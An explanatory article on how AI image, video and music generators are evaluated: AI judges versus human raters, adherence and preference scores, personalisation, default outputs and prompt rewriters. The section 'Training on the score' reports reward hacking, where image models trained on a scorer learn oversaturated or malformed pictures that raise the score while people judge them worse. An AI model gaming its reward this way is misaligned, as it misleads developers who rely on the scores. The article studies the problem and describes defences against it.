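A long editing session doesn't always degrade the image. Dorfman and colleagues put an ordinary model through 40 edits that kept swapping a dog for a cat and a living room for a beach, and the pictures stayed clean. But each swap replaced the old content, so the model didn't have to preserve anything for long, and the living room looked different each time it came back. The volunteer's task is harder because the same family has to stay on the same hill.

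If an icon starts to deteriorate, it may help to return to the last clean version and ask for all the later changes at once. ACEdit's training uses a similar idea. The model that supervises the editor receives the original picture and one combined instruction, so it never works from a damaged copy.

### How the judge changes the score

The 53% can't go into the table above because Dorfman and colleagues used a different judge, Google's Gemma 4. They also retested the FLUX version of MT-OPSD. With GPT-4o as the judge, Zhao and colleagues had found that their training raised this model's completion rate from 12% to 38%. With Gemma as the judge, the rate rose only from 9% to 10%.

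The judge may not be the only reason for the difference, since Dorfman and colleagues generated new pictures. But requiring ten successes in a row magnifies any difference in strictness. A success rate of 38% over ten edits corresponds to 91% per edit, and 10% corresponds to 79%. By both judges' assessments, the training made severe visual breakdown much rarer.

A judge can also apply odd standards consistently. Gemma gave the untouched photographs an average image-quality score of only 3.57 out of 5, apparently because its instructions said they were AI-generated. This does little harm when comparing tools on the same photographs, but it makes the absolute scores hard to interpret.

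Rankings can reverse when the benchmark changes. GPT-Image-2 finished ahead of Nano Banana Pro on LME-Bench. *MTEdit* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested both on 100 chains of eight edits, with Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus as the judge. By the eighth edit, Nano Banana Pro led by 8.83 to 7.11 out of 10 for following instructions and by 7.51 to 5.81 for consistency.

The two studies used different edits and judges, and they also defined consistency differently. LME-Bench compares each picture with the one just before it, while Chen and colleagues compare it with the original and take into account all the instructions so far. A face that changes slightly at every step could pass the first test ten times and fail the second. GPT-Image-2's pictures lost hardly any visual quality over the eight edits, so a user might not notice the drift without looking back at the original.

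Someone building an editing tool should therefore compare each result with both the previous picture and the first one, and have people check a sample of the judge's decisions. The comparisons should also include some pairs of identical pictures, to measure how often the judge reports changes that aren't there.

### Clips made for each clip used

Some video makers have reported how much material they generated compared with how much they could use. The Toronto studio shy kids made the short film *air head* in 2024 with an early version of Sora, OpenAI's video generator. Patrick Cederberg of the studio told the trade site fxguide that they generated roughly 300 times as much footage as they used. In June 2025, the film-maker PJ Accetturo made a television advertisement for the betting company Kalshi with Google's Veo 3. He reported needing 300 to 400 generations to get 15 usable clips, or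 20 to 27 for each usable clip.

The two figures come from models that are now old, and they aren't directly comparable. One is a ratio of footage and the other a ratio of clips, and the projects had different standards, so the figures don't show that video tools improved tenfold in a year. *air head* needed the same character, a man with a yellow balloon for a head, to look right in every shot, while the advertisement jumped between unrelated absurd scenes. Film-makers also discard most of what they shoot with a camera, so some of the waste is ordinary editing.

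Comparable counts for music are hard to find. For music and video, the total running time of everything the user played measures effort better than the number of files, because a listener needs three minutes to hear a three-minute song, whereas the volunteer can reject a picture at a glance.

### 624 prompts and the question of control

In a well-known case, Jason Allen reported entering at least 624 prompts in Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a digital art prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. He then retouched and enlarged the picture with other software. In 2023, the US Copyright Office refused to register it because Allen wouldn't exclude the parts that Midjourney had generated. Allen sued in a federal court in Colorado the following year, arguing that the prompts had expressed a human artist's vision.

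In a January 2025 report on whether AI outputs can have copyright, the Office concluded that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone don't give users enough control to count as authors of the result. Revising a prompt many times doesn't change this, because copyright protects original expression, not hard work. The Office compared repeated prompting to re-rolling dice, because it gives the user more results to choose from but no more control over any of them.

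For someone who enters the same prompt repeatedly, the comparison is fair. Generating 624 pictures and picking one takes a lot of work, but the pick conveys at most 9.3 bits of information (log₂ 624) about what the person wants, less than they could convey by answering five questions with four options each.

The comparison is less fair to someone who studies each picture and changes the prompt in response, since every revision can add information. In the copying tests, blind rewrites achieved about half as much improvement as people did, which suggests that such users improve their pictures partly by chance and partly through deliberate changes. We can't tell from Allen's total how much each contributed to the picture.

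The Office took a different view of tools that let people select and change part of a picture. It said that these tools can give the user control over individual elements, and that whether the result qualifies for copyright depends on the case. This control requires the rest of the picture to stay the same while the user changes one part.

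## Scoring outputs against the prompt and against human preferences

Logs record how much work people put into getting a picture, but not how good it was. A developer comparing two versions of a model may have tens of thousands of pictures, too many to have people rate each one, so developers rely on automatic scores. An adherence score estimates how well a picture matches its prompt, and a preference score estimates how much people will like it. Both usually use only the prompt and the picture.

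### From a prompt to a number

Take the prompt "a red bicycle leaning against a blue door". An early way to score a picture of it was CLIPScore, which uses CLIP, the network that measured similarity in the DALL-E copying experiment. CLIP turns the picture into a list of numbers, u, and the prompt into another, v. Its training makes the two lists point in similar directions when a picture and a caption belong together. Marjit, Baiju and colleagues (2026), in *DynEval*, describe the score as a cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the lists:

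cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

This gives one number for the whole picture, so it can't show what went wrong. It also measures details poorly. If the prompt asks for a red bicycle against a blue door, a picture of a blue bicycle against a red door might score almost as well as the right one, because it contains the same objects and colors.

*TIFA* (2023) introduced a more informative method. A language model turns the prompt into questions with expected answers, a vision model answers them by looking at the picture, and the score is the share of answers that match. The bicycle prompt yields five questions:

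1. Is there a bicycle?
2. Is the bicycle red?
3. Is there a door?
4. Is the door blue?
5. Is the bicycle leaning against the door?

If the picture shows a red bicycle standing upright a metre in front of a blue door, it passes every question except the last. It scores 4/5, or 0.8, and the developer can see what to fix. Davidsonian Scene Graph, a similar method from the same year, also records which questions depend on others. If there is no door, the questions about its colour and about the leaning fail automatically, so the picture gets no credit for a blue wall.

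VQAScore, from 2024, puts the whole prompt into one question, such as "Does this image show a red bicycle leaning against a blue door?" The score is the probability a vision model assigns to the answer "Yes".

Suppose the user also wanted a child's bicycle and dusk light but mentioned neither, and the picture shows an adult's bicycle at noon. The picture meets four of the user's seven wishes, or 0.57, but its adherence score is still 0.8. If the model corrects the leaning, the adherence score rises to 1.0, but the picture still meets only five of the seven wishes, or 0.71. That figure also treats all the wishes as equally important, though the child's bicycle may matter more than the colour of the door if the picture is for a six-year-old's birthday card.

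### How the scores have held up

For several years the standard test of prompt adherence was GenEval, released in 2023. It uses an object detector to look for the objects in the prompt and CLIP to check their colours. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) collected more than 23,000 human judgments for *GenEval 2* to see whether the original test still worked. When GenEval was new, it agreed with people on 83% of pictures. By 2025 it scored good models far too low. People passed 93.1% of the pictures from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, while GenEval passed 75.4%.

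The detector was trained to recognise objects from an older collection of photographs, and newer models draw them differently. Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift. *EPIC* (2026) reports a check on one recent system, in which GPT-5.5 reviewed pictures that GenEval had failed. GPT-5.5's verdicts differed from GenEval's in every category, including colours, counts and positions.

GenEval 2 replaces the detector with questions. Its 800 prompts each contain three to ten "atoms" (objects, attributes, counts or relations), with one question per atom. Its scoring method, Soft-TIFA, averages the probabilities of the right answers. For the bicycle picture, these might be 0.99, 0.98, 0.99, 0.97 and 0.10. The ordinary average is 0.81, which estimates how much of the prompt came out right. The geometric mean (the fifth root of the product of the five numbers) is 0.62. A single bad failure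 lowers the geometric mean more, so Kamath and colleagues use it to estimate whether the whole prompt came out right.

Of the three metrics, Soft-TIFA agreed best with human judgments, with an AUROC of 94.5%, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore and 91.6% for TIFA. AUROC is the chance that a picture people passed scores higher than one they failed, so guessing would give 50%. But Soft-TIFA is better at ranking pictures than at estimating how many are fully correct. It gave Gemini 2.5 Flash Image a score of 44.6, but people judged only 31.0% of the model's pictures fully correct. Marjit and colleagues have since trained their own scorer, and report that across 11 benchmarks it agrees with people better overall than existing scorers do.

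The best model in the human evaluation, Qwen-Image with rewritten prompts, got 85.3% of atoms right but only 35.8% of whole prompts. Small failure rates compound across the atoms in a prompt. If each atom had an independent 85.3% chance of success, about 38% of prompts of these lengths would be fully right.

### What an AI judge misses

Current models do much better on some newer tests. *UniGenBench++* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses 600 prompts in English and Chinese, in short and long versions, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. The top model, listed as GPT-4o-1.5, scores 95.7 out of 100, Google's Nano Banana Pro scores 94.0, and DALL-E 3 scores 69.7.

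As a check on the judge, Gemini, five people answered 1,200 of the same yes-or-no questions. Gemini agreed with the majority on 86% of them, while each person agreed with the majority of the other four on about 95%.

The 86% agreement is only slightly better than the 83% a judge would get by always answering yes, since people answered yes to 992 of the 1,200 questions. Gemini also passed 73 of the 208 items that people failed, or about a third. A developer who uses such a judge to catch bad pictures before users see them should expect many to get through.

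The judge is much better at comparing models, since its mistakes partly cancel over many pictures. Gemini and the human majority ranked ten models in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. But the ten models differed widely, with human scores from 60.8 to 94.2, and two closely matched models would be harder to separate. Wang and colleagues estimate that calibrating a ranking like this takes 600 to 800 human-checked items. With 100 to 200 items, the correlation with the full human ranking averaged 0.59 to 0.73.

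How often AI judges agree with people depends on the task. *TRACE-Bench* (2026), which tests pictures that combine several reference images, reports that four AI judges matched people on 85.4% to 88.4% of checks. *GenOlympiad* (2026) reports 95.3% agreement for its pass-or-fail verdicts.

A developer can check some requirements without an AI judge. In *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) ask an image generator for scenes of coloured circles, squares and triangles. A program finds each patch of colour, classifies its shape and measures its position. To test "left of", for instance, it compares the average horizontal positions of two groups of shapes. A picture passes only if it meets every requirement.

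OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 solved 86.9% of these tasks, including 97.7% of the simplest fifth and 65.7% of the most complex fifth. On a harder set, GPT-Image-2.5 solved 21.4% and GPT-Image-2 solved 10.3%. Models did worst when they had to relate one group's count to another's. They passed only 31% of the harder set's checks for equal numbers of two kinds of object. Fixed rules won't change as image models improve, but they work only for things a program can measure, such as triangles, which few users want pictures of.

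Editing has its own benchmarks. *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests edits where the model has to work out what the result should look like, such as how a scene will change over time. The best of 58 systems, GPT-Image-2.5, got 56.6% right. Recent models mostly kept the picture consistent and plausible, so the main difficulty was working out the right result.

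### Wishes that drop off the checklist

An adherence score can also miss a wish that the user did put in the prompt. *FiRe* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that checks and corrects its own pictures. It summarises the prompt, breaks the summary into small requirements, writes a question about each one, and edits the parts of the picture that fail. The summary keeps concrete details such as objects, colours, counts and positions, but drops words that the researchers consider subjective or impossible to verify, such as "beautiful", "vibrant" and "aesthetic". During training, they also used a score that filters the prompt in the same way and then takes the share of questions answered yes.

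The filter makes sense because careful people may disagree about subjective qualities, such as whether a picture is vibrant. Most people would agree on the answer to "Is the oven pink?", and the model can act on that answer. In the UniGenBench++ study, 12.5% of the disagreements between Gemini and the human majority came from subjective or underspecified criteria.

But subjective words can express most of what a user wants. Suppose the hiking-club volunteer types "a friendly, welcoming icon with a green hill and two walkers". Filtering might remove "friendly" and "welcoming", leaving checks for the icon, the hill, its colour and the walkers. An icon of two grim-looking walkers on a green hill would pass them all. The self-correction would also stop, because the model ends the process when every requirement passes.

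A developer could restore the question by asking the vision model, "Would a nervous beginner feel welcome?", but the answer would be a guess about beginners, not a reading of the picture. It is better to ask several volunteers what made an icon feel welcoming to them. If they mention smiling faces, gentle slopes and children, the developer can turn those into questions. TIFA lets people add their own questions, so a developer who knows a user's unstated wishes can score those too. Questions about the child's bicycle and the dusk light would then lower the bicycle picture's score to 0.57.

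### From votes to a preference score

A preference model avoids checklists. Developers show people two pictures made from the same prompt, ask which they prefer, and train a network to predict the answer. The network gives each picture a score r, and the standard Bradley-Terry formula turns two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

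The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when one leads by 1, and 88% when one leads by 2. The Elo ratings on image leaderboards use the same formula in different units.

Training repeatedly adjusts the network to reduce −ln P(chosen picture preferred to rejected picture), averaged over all the votes. Suppose the network gives the chosen picture a score of 1 and the rejected one a score of 2. It has then predicted only a 27% chance of the actual vote, so the penalty is −ln 0.27, or 1.31. If the scores were swapped, the penalty would be 0.31. Developers usually start from an existing network. HPSv2 and PickScore, two of the best-known preference models, are versions of CLIP trained further on people's choices, while ImageReward builds on BLIP, another network that connects pictures and text.

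The score is an average over everyone who voted. Suppose 100 hiking clubs compare an icon of a family on a hill with one of a lone climber, and 60 prefer the family. The best-fitting gap between the scores is ln(60/40), or 0.41, and the model correctly predicts a 60% chance that a club will prefer the family. But a tool that always delivers the higher-scoring picture gives every club the family, so 40 of the 100 get the icon they like less. Collecting more votes would make the 60% estimate more precise, but the tool would still give every club the same icon.

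The majority's choice suits fewer clubs when several preferences matter. If clubs also split 60 to 40 on colour and on style, and the three preferences are unrelated, only 21.6% of clubs (0.6³) prefer the majority's choice on all three. The average is the right guide for someone who needs one poster to please a crowd, but it poorly predicts what one volunteer wants.

A single score also can't represent majority preferences that form a cycle. Suppose a third of clubs rank the three icons family, boot, climber; another third rank them boot, climber, family; and the rest rank them climber, family, boot. The family then beats the boot, the boot beats the climber, and the climber beats the family, each by two to one. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three icons the same score, so it predicts an even split for every pair.

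Preference models can also be poor at predicting average preferences. *WeGenBench* (2026) compares automatic rankings of image models, based on how good their images look, with a ranking based on human votes. The rank correlation was only 0.24 for HPSv3, a newer version of HPSv2, and 0.83 for the benchmark's own method, which compares images with reference examples. The comparison calls for some caution because the testers' own method won, but 0.24 is low enough to justify checking any preference model against fresh votes before using it.

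### Training on the score

Developers also use these scores to train image models. In reinforcement learning, the model makes pictures, a scorer rates them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more common. If the scorer overrates some kinds of picture, the model will learn to make them. This is called reward hacking, which *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines as scores rising while people judge the pictures to be worse or to contain unwanted patterns.

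*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) trained an open model, Janus-Pro, on several scores in turn. Training on HPS, a preference score, shifted its pictures towards bright backgrounds and unrealistically strong colours. Training on an object detector's score, which rewards pictures for containing the requested objects, shifted them towards plain scenes with the object in the middle. The score used in training usually rose while other kinds of score stagnated or fell.

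Whichever score was used in training, the pictures also contained malformed objects, such as bent tennis rackets, extra limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. To find out why training hadn't removed them, Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs in which one picture had visible faults and the other didn't. HPS gave the clean picture the higher score in 53% of pairs, which is about chance. Aesthetic Score, which rates looks alone, did so in only 42%, and ImageReward in 68%, counting ties as half. The detector couldn't distinguish the pictures in 143 of the 202 pairs, since it still counts a bent racket as a racket.

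Their remedy, ArtifactReward, scores a picture by the probability that a vision model answers "no" when asked whether the picture contains faults. They used about 200 example pictures to refine the wording of the question. The table shows scores out of 100 for the larger of two Janus-Pro models, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Training | Consistency with prompt | Realism | Looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4 | 54.7 | 55.3 |
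| HPS | 41.6 | 47.5 | 65.3 |
| Object detector | 44.5 | 51.7 | 54.4 |
| HPS and detector | 47.8 | 57.0 | 67.6 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 42.6 | 66.1 | 58.2 |

HPS training made the pictures better-looking but less realistic and slightly less faithful to the prompt. Adding ArtifactReward made them much more realistic but removed most of the gain in looks. Combining HPS with the detector improved all three scores, although Hong and colleagues still saw oversaturated colours and malformed objects.

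Training the smaller model with HPS, however, raised its consistency, realism and aesthetic scores on the same benchmark. Either the training did more good than harm in this case, or GPT-4o also missed faults that the researchers could see. In both cases, someone who read only the benchmark scores would have found nothing wrong.

The scorer used in training shouldn't be the only one used for evaluation. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) has a second vision model from a different developer answer the same GenEval 2 questions. It also asks that model four yes-or-no questions about visual styles, regardless of the prompt, to detect habitual styles that nobody requested. The maker of an icon tool could similarly count the icons that contain a sunset the user never mentioned. Two vision models may share a blind spot, so people should still look at a sample of the outputs.

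Scoring by program helps with requirements a program can check. Li and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on their coloured shapes and raised its success rate on such tasks from 2.8% to 28.3%. Their reward penalises meeting one easy requirement while ignoring the others. Adding the shapes to ordinary training, which included PickScore, also improved general benchmark results and human preference. Bright colours don't affect a program that measures the distance between two circles, but such a program can't score how welcoming a picture is.

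### Learning one person's taste

Averaging fails the 40 clubs that wanted the climber, so an obvious answer is to learn each user's taste separately. *PrefGen* (Mo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this from a small set of pictures the user has liked and disliked. Given a new prompt, it is designed to generate the picture that user is most likely to like.

A vision-language model converts the user's examples into lists of numbers. Some lists capture what separates this user's likes from their dislikes, and others capture traits that stay the same from prompt to prompt. The system adds a summary of one liked picture and passes all of this to the image generator with the prompt. The generator can then follow the prompt while adjusting colours, style and composition to the user's taste.

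Mo and colleagues report that PrefGen matches preferences better than other methods, but much of the evidence comes from simulated users. Claude 3.5 Sonnet simulated 50,153 users, each assigned about 50 visual attributes to like or dislike. These users marked nearly a million pictures, and the main benchmark uses 136 of them. A simulated user applies a fixed list of tastes, so its preferences are easier to learn than those of a person who changes their mind or can't say why they like a picture.

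The test data also include 347 real users and 3,838 pictures from Pick-a-Pic, a collection of people's choices, but the researchers removed pictures that conflicted with widely shared preferences. This probably removed a lot of noise, but may also have excluded people with unusual tastes, who have the most to gain from a personal model.

The signal is faint. In one of their tests, a simple classifier used the numbers that summarise a user's examples to identify that user from among 300. It was right roughly one time in 15, about 20 times better than chance.

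A user's taste can differ from what they want for a particular job, so even a perfect model of their taste could get their intent wrong. The volunteer may love dark, stormy mountain photographs, but the club's icon should be cheerful. A system that had learned from the volunteer's favorite photographs would make the icon worse. Personal taste is most useful for choices that the user has delegated and that don't depend on the job. A builder should test a model of taste on new jobs by the same person, including some where the person's usual style would be wrong.

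### Attractive pictures that miss the brief

A small experiment shows that how good a picture looks can differ from how well it serves its purpose. For *Algorithmic Creativity* (Canossa, Berger and colleagues, 2026), 25 students had 30 minutes to design a Brutalist medieval castle in Midjourney, a task that a commercial design studio uses when hiring artists. The students came mainly from technical courses and a design academy. A questionnaire measured their visual literacy (experience and knowledge of visual design), knowledge of AI and experience with prompting. Three of the studio's artists then rated each student's final picture from 1 to 5, without knowing who had made it.

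Visual literacy predicted how well the picture fulfilled the brief (β = 0.136, p = 0.009) but not how appealing it was (β = 0.013, p = 0.796). Knowledge of AI and experience with prompting predicted neither. Canossa and colleagues suggest that the tool makes attractive pictures for almost anyone, but visual literacy still helps people fulfill the brief. This would explain why a preference score can fail to distinguish a skilled user's picture from a beginner's.

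The finding is tentative. The researchers tested nine relationships, and a strict correction for that many tests would require a p-value below about 0.006. The simple correlation between visual literacy and fulfilling the brief was only 0.35, which in a group of 25 could easily arise by chance. The relationship became significant only when the analysis accounted for the other two kinds of knowledge.

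The brief also came from the studio, not the students. The closest measure of intent fidelity was the students' rating of how near the result came to what they had first imagined. The ratings averaged 3.62 out of 5, and none of the three kinds of knowledge predicted them. Trained designers may have started with more exacting ideas and so judged their results more harshly, but the study can't confirm that.

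### Video and music

Question lists work for video too, but some answers depend on the order of events. A video of a dog dropping a ball and then picking it up contains the same still frames as the reverse, so a judge that looks at frames one by one can't tell them apart. Yang and colleagues describe two benchmarks for such problems. Physics-IQ tests whether generated clips follow real physical processes, and RISE-Video tests whether a model can infer unstated rules and follow them as a scene develops.

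For music, developers can compare a clip with its prompt using CLAP, a counterpart of CLIP for sound. Again, a single similarity score can't show whether the tempo or the instrument was wrong. The MIRA benchmark's separate scores for stated and implied traits are more useful. A listener who wanted a particular tune would still have to judge the result by ear.

### Choosing a score

The right score depends on the question the builder is trying to answer.

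| Question | What to use |
|---|---|
| Does the picture contain what the prompt asked for? | A question list with a recent vision model, or a program where it can measure the answer |
| Which of two models follows prompts better? | The same questions over hundreds of prompts, with people checking a sample |
| Which picture will most people like better? | Blind votes, or a preference model tested on recent votes |
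| Can users reproduce a picture they can see? | People comparing the result with the goal image |
| Has training led the model to exploit a score? | A different scorer, counts of unrequested styles, and people looking for faults |
| Is this what the user wanted? | The user's own rating |

No other score can replace the last one when the user left wishes out of the prompt, when the request depends mostly on a word like "friendly", or when people's tastes differ. The same is true when the user's goal has changed since they wrote the prompt, because every adherence score still measures the output against the old goal.

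Builders can test how well an automatic score substitutes for asking users whether they are satisfied. They need about 200 pictures that users made for their own purposes, half of which satisfied the person who asked for them. They then pair each satisfying picture with each unsatisfying one and count how often the satisfying one scores higher. This is the same AUROC measure as before, but with the user's satisfaction in place of a match with the prompt. With 100 pictures of each kind, a result between 42% and 58% could come from a score that is unrelated to satisfaction. If a score reaches 90%, builders could safely use it to choose which of several drafts to show first. A score that reaches 65% would still rank the wrong picture higher in about a third of pairs.

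The wording of the rating question also matters. If asked "Do you like this picture?", the volunteer might say yes because the jagged peak is handsome, even if they wouldn't use it. "Would you use this for the club?" is a better test of whether the icon is what they wanted, especially if they see it at its real size on a phone screen when they answer.

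## Deciding what the system may fill in by itself

The volunteer types "an app icon for a hiking club" and gets a jagged peak at sunset, though the request mentioned neither a peak nor a sunset. A builder who wants to change such details has to know where they came from.

Some of the details the system fills in come from its training data. If most captioned pictures of hiking show mountains, the model will mostly draw mountains. Later training on people's votes can also push a model towards bright backgrounds and strong colours, whatever the subject. A rewriter may add other details before the prompt reaches the generator. Some tools now also use stored information about the user. With permission, Google's Gemini app draws on Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search so that a short prompt is enough (Sharon, 2026, *The Gemini app is bringing personalized image creation to more users*).

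*Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) uses the term "attribute hallucination" for details that the prompt doesn't imply. For example, "a doctor" may consistently produce a man in a white coat, and "a wedding cake" a tall, tiered white one. "Hallucination" is a harsh word for this, because every picture has to include details the prompt doesn't imply. One white coat is harmless, but it's a problem if every doctor is a man in a white coat, and users can't detect that pattern from a single picture.

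### Counting what nobody asked for

In *DIMCIM*, Teotia, Ross and colleagues (2025) measured defaults by testing whether a model varies a detail when the prompt leaves it open, and whether it can produce the rarer versions on request. They wrote 930 bare prompts about 30 everyday subjects, such as "A table in a living room", and 14,641 prompts that each added one attribute, such as "metal".

A vision model then estimated the probability that each picture showed each attribute. An attribute's score is its average probability minus the average for the alternatives. Suppose pictures of tables average 0.9 for wood and 0.1 each for glass, metal and plastic. Wood scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and each of the others scores 0.1 − (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3 ≈ −0.27. The measure of variety is 1 minus the average of these scores, ignoring their signs. In this example it is 0.6. An image generator that drew all four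 materials equally often would score 1.

All four models in the test mostly drew wooden tables, passenger aircraft and perched birds, even though some could draw glass tables, military aircraft and flying birds when asked. For one model trained on a known collection of pictures, the attribute scores of its output correlated at 0.85 with those of the training pictures. But the model rarely drew flying birds unprompted, even though they were fairly common in the training data, so adding more pictures won't fix every default.

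Variety also depends on guidance, the setting that controls how strongly the prompt steers each step of generation. Raising it from 2 to 7.5 in one model improved the score for producing attributes on request from 0.261 to 0.315, but lowered the variety score from 0.839 to 0.802. Teotia and colleagues also report that larger models vary less by default. That finding is weaker because the four models compared also differed in design and training data, and their variety scores ranged only from 0.785 to 0.815.

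Equal shares are a questionable goal. Most people who ask for a table in a living room probably expect wood, and many users would be surprised if a quarter of the aircraft a tool drew were military. Counting outputs shows the default, but the builder still has to ask users whether they would have chosen it.

To audit a tool's defaults:

1. Generate 100 pictures from one bare prompt, with a new seed each time and personalisation switched off.
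2. List the open attributes. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026) gives a useful starting list: gender, age, ethnicity, hair colour, clothing colour, number of people, background, viewpoint and time of day. Look through the first 20 pictures and add anything else that keeps recurring.
3. Have a vision model label every picture, and have people check a sample of the labels.
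4. Repeat with prompt rewriting switched off.
5. For each strong default, ask for an alternative by name in another 100 pictures.

The results for the hiking icon might look like this (the numbers are invented, and each is out of 100):

| Commonest choice | Rewriting on | Rewriting off | Alternative, when requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jagged peak | 88 | 84 | Gentle hill: 97 |
| Sunset | 71 | 9 | Midday: 96 |
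| One adult | 64 | 61 | Family with small children: 58 |

In this example, the generator adds the peak, and users can remove it by asking for a hill. The rewriter adds the sunset. The lone adult is the worst of the three because the model often fails to draw a family even when the prompt asks for one, so better wording won't solve the volunteer's problem. If something appears in 84 of 100 pictures, its true rate could be roughly 76% to 90%, and something that appears in none of them could still have a true rate of up to 3%.

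### Stock pictures for unfamiliar words

Defaults are easiest to see when the model can't make sense of the prompt. A language model can reply that it doesn't understand, but an image generator normally returns a picture anyway. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "default images" for the near-identical pictures that a model returns for many unrelated prompts.

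They wrote 130 prompts that Midjourney was unlikely to recognise, including invented names, misspelt words, web addresses, and Finnish and Tagalog nouns. They ran each prompt once with the same seed and sorted the 520 resulting pictures by eye. Ten images recurred, including one they named "Lady-Birdhead", a woman with a bird where her hat should be. The shared seed explains some of the likeness. When they changed it, the same prompt produced different stock pictures with only some motifs in common.

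To look for the effect in ordinary use, they collected 757,728 pictures that Midjourney users had made from prompts of at most 25 characters. They grouped pictures that looked alike and removed groups whose prompts had similar words or meanings. That left 4,715 groups with 36,243 pictures, just under 5% of the collection. The share among all Midjourney pictures is probably lower, because longer prompts usually contain a word the model has learned, and that word dominates the picture.

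Simonen and colleagues also showed 48 people four pictures with their prompts and asked how satisfied they would be with each. They had generated two of the pictures after secretly replacing part of the prompt with a nonsense word. The picture that should have had a raven scored 4.9 out of 7, slightly more than the 4.6 for a picture made from its actual prompt. The one that should have had leaves and flowers scored 2.6, and a full default image scored 2.4. Four pictures are too few to generalise from, but the raven result suggests that people can overlook a missing detail if the picture still looks plausible.

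Their main advice is that tools should show which words they couldn't interpret. This matters more when a tool uses a rewriter. The rewriter can turn the Tagalog word "gubat" into "forest" and get the right picture. But if the volunteer's club has an invented name, the rewriter may make up a meaning for it, and the volunteer will get a specific, convincing picture with no sign that the meaning was a guess.

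### From extra adjectives to hidden reasoning

Early rewriting tools simply added keywords that tended to make pictures look better. Developers then trained language models to expand prompts. *VisualPrompter* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested three of these models on four image generators and checked the pictures against the original prompts. Without rewriting, the pictures met 78.4% of the requirements on average. The figure was 76.2% with Promptist, 74.6% with NeuroPrompts and 53.5% with BeautifulPrompt. The extra words often had nothing to do with the request.

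VisualPrompter, their own system, first makes a picture, checks it for each thing the user mentioned, and expands only the parts of the prompt that are missing from the picture. If the red bicycle stands upright when it should lean against the blue door, the new prompt describes the leaning in more detail. The system raised the average to 83.0%. That score is somewhat inflated, because the system finds the missing parts with the same kind of vision model that the test uses to grade the final picture. The system also adds style keywords at the end that the user didn't ask for.

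Newer systems reason about a request before they act on it. *RS-Gen* (Bian, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among four agents. The first works out what words like "him" and "it" refer to in a conversation. The second writes questions about what the request leaves unknown, and the third answers them by reasoning or searching the web. The fourth makes the picture, reviews it and corrects it. Adding these agents to an open editing model raised its score by 19.7 points on RISEBench, a test of edits that require reasoning.

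Reasoning can also lead a rewriter to correct things that weren't mistakes. *Maestro* (2025) warns that a language model may judge a fantastical request illogical and "fix" it, and that the picture can drift further from the request with each round of revision. Maestro therefore checks revisions against what the user asked for.

All these methods need an extra language model for every picture. Abdulrahman, Poupart and Kothawade (2026), in *Rewriting Without a Rewriter*, instead build the rewriting into the text encoder, the part of an image model that turns words into numbers for the generator. During training, the model starts a picture from the plain prompt. At each step, the generator predicts which way to move the noisy picture, once from the plain prompt and once from a rewritten version. Training adjusts the encoder to make the two predictions agree:

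loss = ‖v(plain prompt) − v(rewritten prompt)‖²

Here v is the predicted direction. A second loss trains spare positions after the prompt to encode the meaning of the words that the rewrite adds. For "a cherry tree in winter", these include "bare" and "snow-covered".

The table shows what percentage of the requirements Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's pictures met. Some prompts only needed more detail, while others needed the model to infer something.

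| | Needs detail | Needs inference | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 69.3 | 37.7 | 1.00× |
| Large rewriter | 72.1 | 50.8 | 1.64× |
| Built into the encoder | 72.4 | 43.0 | 1.01× |

The new encoder matches the rewriter on detail but keeps only 41% of the rewriter's gain on inference. Abdulrahman and colleagues acknowledge that it also learns the rewriter's mistakes.

*Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* shows how a prompt rewriter's additions can end up in the image model itself. In its example, the prompt "four brown monkeys" produces three monkeys, and a vision model writes a better prompt for retraining. The new prompt specifies four monkeys but also adds a mossy log and golden sunset light. In the experiments, 59% to 74% of such rewrites added a setting or lighting that nobody had requested. When the researchers told the rewriter to include a sunset every time,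 sunsets went from 2.2% of the retrained model's pictures to more than 80%. Turning off rewriting wouldn't remove them, because the image model had learned to add them.

Their remedy is to write the revised prompt twice, once with "four" and once with "three", and to train on the difference:

target = v(user's prompt) + λw(σ) × [v(revision with "four") − v(revision with "three")]

The log and the sunset appear in both revisions, so they cancel. The multiplier λ sets the size of the correction, and w(σ) = 2σ makes it stronger at high noise levels σ, when the layout takes shape. With this method, sunsets stayed below 4%, and the models still got better at following prompts.

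### When rewriting helps

The strongest evidence for rewriting comes from *GenOlympiad*, a set of 801 very difficult prompts. The strict score credits a picture only if it meets every hard requirement, while the relaxed score gives partial credit. Rewriting the prompts with OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Sol raised GPT-Image-2.5's strict score from 14.9 to 33.0 and its relaxed score from 29.6 to 48.9. PromptEnhancer-32B, a dedicated rewriter, barely changed the strict score and lowered the relaxed score slightly, to 28.4. The table gives strict scores.

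| Type of prompt | No rewriting | PromptEnhancer-32B | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 14.9 | 15.1 | 33.0 |
| Hidden calculation | 6.5 | 15.2 | 55.8 |
| Accurate text | 30.4 | 26.9 | 62.2 |
| Contrary to common sense | 23.0 | 21.3 | 33.0 |
| Space and perspective | 18.4 | 8.9 | 12.5 |

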